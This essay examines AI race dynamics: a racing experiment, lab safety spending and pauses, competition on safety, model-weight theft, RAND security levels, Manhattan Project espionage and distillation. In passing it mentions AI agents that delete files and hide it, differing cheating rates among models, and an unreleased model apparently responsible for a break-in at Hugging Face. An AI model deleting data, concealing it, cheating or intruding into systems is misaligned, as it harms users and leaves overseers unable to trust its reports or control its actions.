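*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested a simplified AI race on 338 people recruited online. Each person played a company competing against one other. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more immediately. The race ended at random after at least five rounds, and the player in front won a large prize. But a winner who had chosen unsafe development might suffer a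 setback and lose everything. The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Both predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance failed. People facing a maximum risk of 90% chose unsafe development about as often as people facing 60%, and a separate measure of their attitude to risk didn't predict their choices.

The findings about racing come from a later search through the data. A player was more likely to choose unsafe development if the opponent had just done so. When the players were level and the player's own last move had been safe, the odds of choosing unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high after an unsafe move by the opponent. This pattern held in several versions of the analysis.

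The result in the title is weaker. When both players had just made safe choices, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The effect didn't hold for players who had just made an unsafe choice.

Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment also can't show that competition causes unsafe behavior, because every participant had a rival and there was no group that worked alone for comparison. The setback hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone. The experiment does suggest that people copy a rival's carelessness, and perhaps a rival's caution. That fits Fudenberg and Koh's account, in which the same two companies can end up either racing or showing restraint.

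### What labs spend and when they wait

The most direct evidence would be a record of how each lab's spending on alignment changed as its rivals caught up, but the labs don't publish one. They also define safety work differently, and much of it, such as blocking requests for dangerous information, isn't alignment research.

In July 2023, OpenAI made the best-known promise of resources for alignment, pledging 20% of the computing power it had secured to aligning AI much more capable than people. Fortune reported the next year that the team responsible never received that much. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". ChatGPT had meanwhile become a huge commercial success, so the pressure to put products first may have come as much from customer demand as from rivals.

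OpenAI has also made its precautions depend partly on those of other labs. In April 2025, it revised its safety framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if another lab released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The framework included conditions meant to limit such adjustments.

Labs sometimes delay releasing a model. Anthropic had a first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that autumn, and Anthropic released Claude the following March, when it was no longer far ahead of publicly available models. The delay may have postponed the commercial race by a few months, but a competitor still started it.

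The delays of 2026 happened under much stronger competition. OpenAI's two training pauses, its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's postponed training run are hard to reconcile with a model in which every lab goes as fast as it can. OpenAI is also spending heavily on monitoring.

But the delays lasted weeks rather than the years in Gan's common rule, and most followed a visible failure or a bad test result. They show that competition leaves labs some room to stop when they can see a problem. They provide little evidence about whether labs would stop for a danger their tests had missed.

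### Competing to be safer

Rivalry could also lead labs to put more effort into safety. Amodei's "Race to the Top" is the best-known version of this claim. Leike's move to Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI offers it some support, since a lab without rivals would have had less to fear from losing him.

Customers give labs another reason to be careful. A business that lets an AI agent handle its files doesn't want one that deletes them and hides it. Cheating rates differ widely among current models, which gives such a business a reason to choose OpenAI or Anthropic and gives the other companies a reason to improve. A lab with no competitors could sell a worse agent for longer, because its customers would have no alternative.

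Reputation matters most after an accident. If one lab's model caused serious harm, its customers could move to a competitor the same week. The threat of losing customers is weaker if people blame the whole industry, and it disappears in a catastrophe that leaves no market.

These incentives are compatible with the race models, but they add a second contest, over safety. In Gan's model, labs compete for a prize that goes more often to whoever arrives first. If buyers and employees preferred the safest lab strongly enough, being careful would improve a lab's chance of winning, and adding rivals could make every lab more careful. Real labs compete on both speed and safety, and nobody has measured which matters more to their customers.

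Buyers can reward only the safety they notice, though, so this second kind of competition does little to encourage research on situations that have never come up. Buyers also have no influence over how a lab handles a model it hasn't released, such as the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.

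## Whether more labs mean more theft

A lab that holds back a dangerous model to work on its alignment is relying on nobody stealing the model in the meantime. The main target is the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because anyone with the weights and enough chips can run a copy. Thieves may also want the lab's research methods, which could help them build their own models.

Suppose a lab is six months ahead of a foreign rival and plans to spend five of those months making its new model safe. If the rival steals the weights after one month, the lead disappears. The lab then has to cut its safety work short or let the rival use the model first.

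The rival may also be less careful. A stolen model keeps the alignment training it has already had, but the thief can train it further and remove the effects. The thief also doesn't get the original lab's monitoring or its staff's knowledge of the model's flaws. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) warns that hostile groups could use stolen models without any oversight. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded companies' safety practices. Anthropic got a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C. Among Chinese companies, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai got a D-, and DeepSeek got an F. But xAI and the French company Mistral also failed, so a careless recipient needn't be Chinese.

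### Several targets with similar secrets

If each lab has a 10% chance of having its best model's weights stolen in a given year, and the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 10% with one lab, 27% with three and 41% with five. The leading labs' models are so similar that a thief needs only one of them.

The chance of a theft depends most on the least secure lab. Suppose three labs have independent 5%, 10% and 40% chances of having their weights stolen, which makes the chance of at least one theft 49%. Eliminating the risk at the safest lab would lower the total only to 46%, while cutting the weakest lab's risk to 10% would lower it to 23%. An attacker who could make only one attempt would choose the weakest lab, so the other labs' precautions would make no difference.

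Extra labs add less risk of theft if they all have the same weakness. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), drew on 20 experts, who judged that even amateurs could exploit the open-source software on which most AI development depends. If a flaw shared by every lab were the only way to steal a model, theft would be no more likely with five labs than with one.

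### How secure the labs are

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, defines five levels of security based on which attackers a lab could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers the lab could probably stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
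| 3 | Criminal groups and disloyal employees | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Most operations by leading intelligence agencies | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

In early December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) cites two people familiar with the matter who placed both companies at or just below level 3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both below it. The difference matters for theft by criminals and disloyal employees, but on either account a determined government could probably steal the models.

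The companies are trying to improve their security. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes how they are recruiting people with experience of foreign spies. Anthropic also postponed its next large training run, partly to secure the weights.

Research methods are harder to protect than model weights because a lab can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but its methods are in code, documents, chat messages and employees' heads. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that someone could give away a valuable idea in conversation at a party.

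Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival that stole six months of new methods would gain as much as it would from having 1.7 times as many chips. A thief can use stolen weights immediately, while stolen methods can improve every model it builds afterwards.

### When one project is a richer prize

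A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail and more money to spend on each. It would probably also get help from government security agencies. Forethought therefore expects that the project's weights would be harder to steal, but that foreign governments would try harder to steal them. They might also start sooner, before the project had its defenses in place. Some weaknesses grow with an organization's size, since every employee and building is a possible way in. A project bigger than all the separate labs combined could therefore be easier to penetrate than those labs.

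Whether a merger reduces theft then depends on how much harder the attackers try. Suppose a foreign intelligence agency mounts one operation a year against each of three labs, and each operation has an independent 20% chance of success. The chance of at least one theft a year is 49%. The labs then merge, and better security halves each operation's chance of success to 10%.

| Operations a year against the merged project | Chance of theft |
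|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 27% |
| 6 | 47% |
| 7 | 52% |
| 10 | 65% |

The merger makes theft less likely if the agency keeps to its original three operations, but more likely if it mounts seven or more. If merging lowered each operation's chance of success only to 15%, five operations would be enough to make theft more likely.

RAND's figures suggest that the agency could easily do this. The most capable states can run more than 100 operations a year of the size that level 4 should stop, but only a handful of the size that calls for level 5. If a merger moved AI from the first group to the second, the budget for an operation could rise a hundredfold. But China may already treat the leading labs as top priorities, which would leave it less room to increase its effort. Constantin writes that the chief executive of Strider, a company that tracks state espionage, told reporters that foreign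 states target big technology companies "in the same way" they target countries.

Forethought suspects that a merger would do more to keep models away from less capable thieves than to stop China, which has the most skill and the strongest motive. That seems right, because a large state can respond to better defenses by mounting a larger operation, while a criminal group that can't get past level 4 security would still fail if it were more motivated.

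A merger would also put the labs' methods in one place. A spy at Google today might learn Google's methods but not Anthropic's, while a well-placed spy in a merged project could learn both.

### The spies at Los Alamos

The Manhattan Project was a single program under military control, with strict rules about who could know what. Most workers at the uranium plants didn't know they were helping to build a bomb. Soviet intelligence still got a detailed description of the plutonium bomb before the Trinity test.

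At least four people at Los Alamos passed secrets to the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had come with the British team, worked on implosion and knew a great deal about the whole design. Theodore Hall arrived as a teenage physicist. David Greenglass, an Army machinist, helped make equipment for the implosion experiments. The historians Harvey Klehr and John Earl Haynes identified the fourth, Oscar Seborer, only in 2019. Fuchs and Hall didn't know about each other, so Soviet intelligence could compare their reports to check that neither was a trick. Another Soviet agent, George Koval, worked at project sites in Tennessee and Ohio.

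Dividing up the work limited the damage in some cases. Greenglass understood only part of what he saw, and his sketches were crude. Fuchs could give away much more because scientists at Los Alamos discussed their work freely with one another.

The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was close to a copy of the American plutonium bomb. In 1951 a committee of the US Congress estimated that spying had saved the Soviet Union at least 18 months. David Holloway wrote in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the Soviet Union could probably have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one, which suggests a saving of roughly two or three years. But the Soviet program was also short of uranium, which stolen designs could not supply. Similarly, stolen AI methods are much less useful to a country without the chips to use them.

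If theft saved a rival AI program even a third as much time as the lower estimate, it would wipe out a half-year lead. The history also gives more reason to worry about a project's size than about how valuable a target it is. Fuchs and Hall both volunteered to help the Soviet Union because of their political beliefs, so Soviet intelligence didn't need an enormous operation to recruit them. A project that employs thousands of people has to assume that a few of them may do the same.

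Nobody knows whether several separate bomb projects would have leaked more. Spies would have had more places to work, but each might have learned less.

### Learning from a model's answers

A competitor can also learn from a model without breaking in, by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, reports that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train one of Alibaba's models.

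Distillation is common and legal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models. In a September 2026 advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models by collecting billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from them since late 2024. The three US agencies say the Chinese government probably knew. The companies allegedly hid behind networks of resellers and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. The agencies also say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on answers from Claude Fable 5.

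ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears". China's commerce ministry had said in July that many American companies distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). In talks that month, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property.

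The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped the Chinese companies. The US agencies call it the "critical core" of the companies' work, and an American official told Reuters it was the main reason the companies had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers said it was only one factor, along with better engineering, algorithms and data.

The second view is more convincing. As AsiaOne notes, distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities, and a developer that uses it still needs a lot of computing power. The advisory also lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025, but neither came out until later that year. This is a reason to be careful with the advisory's details, though it doesn't refute the general accusation, which Anthropic and OpenAI have also made.

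Distillation threatens a lab's lead much less than weight theft does. Distillation gives a competitor selected skills, and only after the stronger model is available to customers. A thief who takes the weights gets the whole model, perhaps before its developer has finished testing it. A lab can protect a dangerous model from distillation by not releasing it, but someone could still steal the weights.

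The number of labs probably makes little difference to distillation. One good model is enough to learn from, so a merged project that sold access to its best model would have much the same problem. With several labs, though, a distiller can switch to another company when one blocks it, and the agencies say Chinese companies try to copy the best features of each American model.

### What tighter security costs

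Security precautions slow research. A lab that worked 10% more slowly because of them would lose about five weeks a year. That delay may be worth accepting to protect a six-month lead over China, but it could eliminate the lab's entire lead over an American competitor. Each lab may therefore choose weaker security than it would accept if its rivals had to take the same precautions. Forethought thinks the US government could solve this without merging the labs, by providing strong security to several projects or requiring it of all of them.

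Tighter security would hinder some alignment research. At level 4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe measures such as reviewing what employees publish, restricting their foreign travel and isolating research areas from one another. At level 5, nobody may do the most sensitive work remotely or work in more than one of the top compartments, and some employees might have to live on site. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that these compartments are a particular problem for AI research, because researchers often need to combine ideas from different areas.

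Outside researchers could lose access altogether. Measures against distillation could also distort their results. The US agencies recommend that companies subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers. An academic who sends a model thousands of automated questions to test its honesty might look like a distiller, and could unknowingly publish results based on altered answers.

Security staff would also find it hard to decide which alignment findings were safe to publish. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give training on human preferences as an example of a method worth stealing, since anyone who had obtained it early could have made every later model more useful and better aligned. A security officer in 2017 would have had good reason to keep the method secret, but its inventors published it, which let other labs build on it.

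Labs don't have to protect everything equally. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that a company could reasonably keep its weights at level 4 and its methods at level 2 if it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights. It could still publish its alignment methods and discuss them with academics, but researchers who needed to look inside its best models would have to do so on its premises, under its rules.
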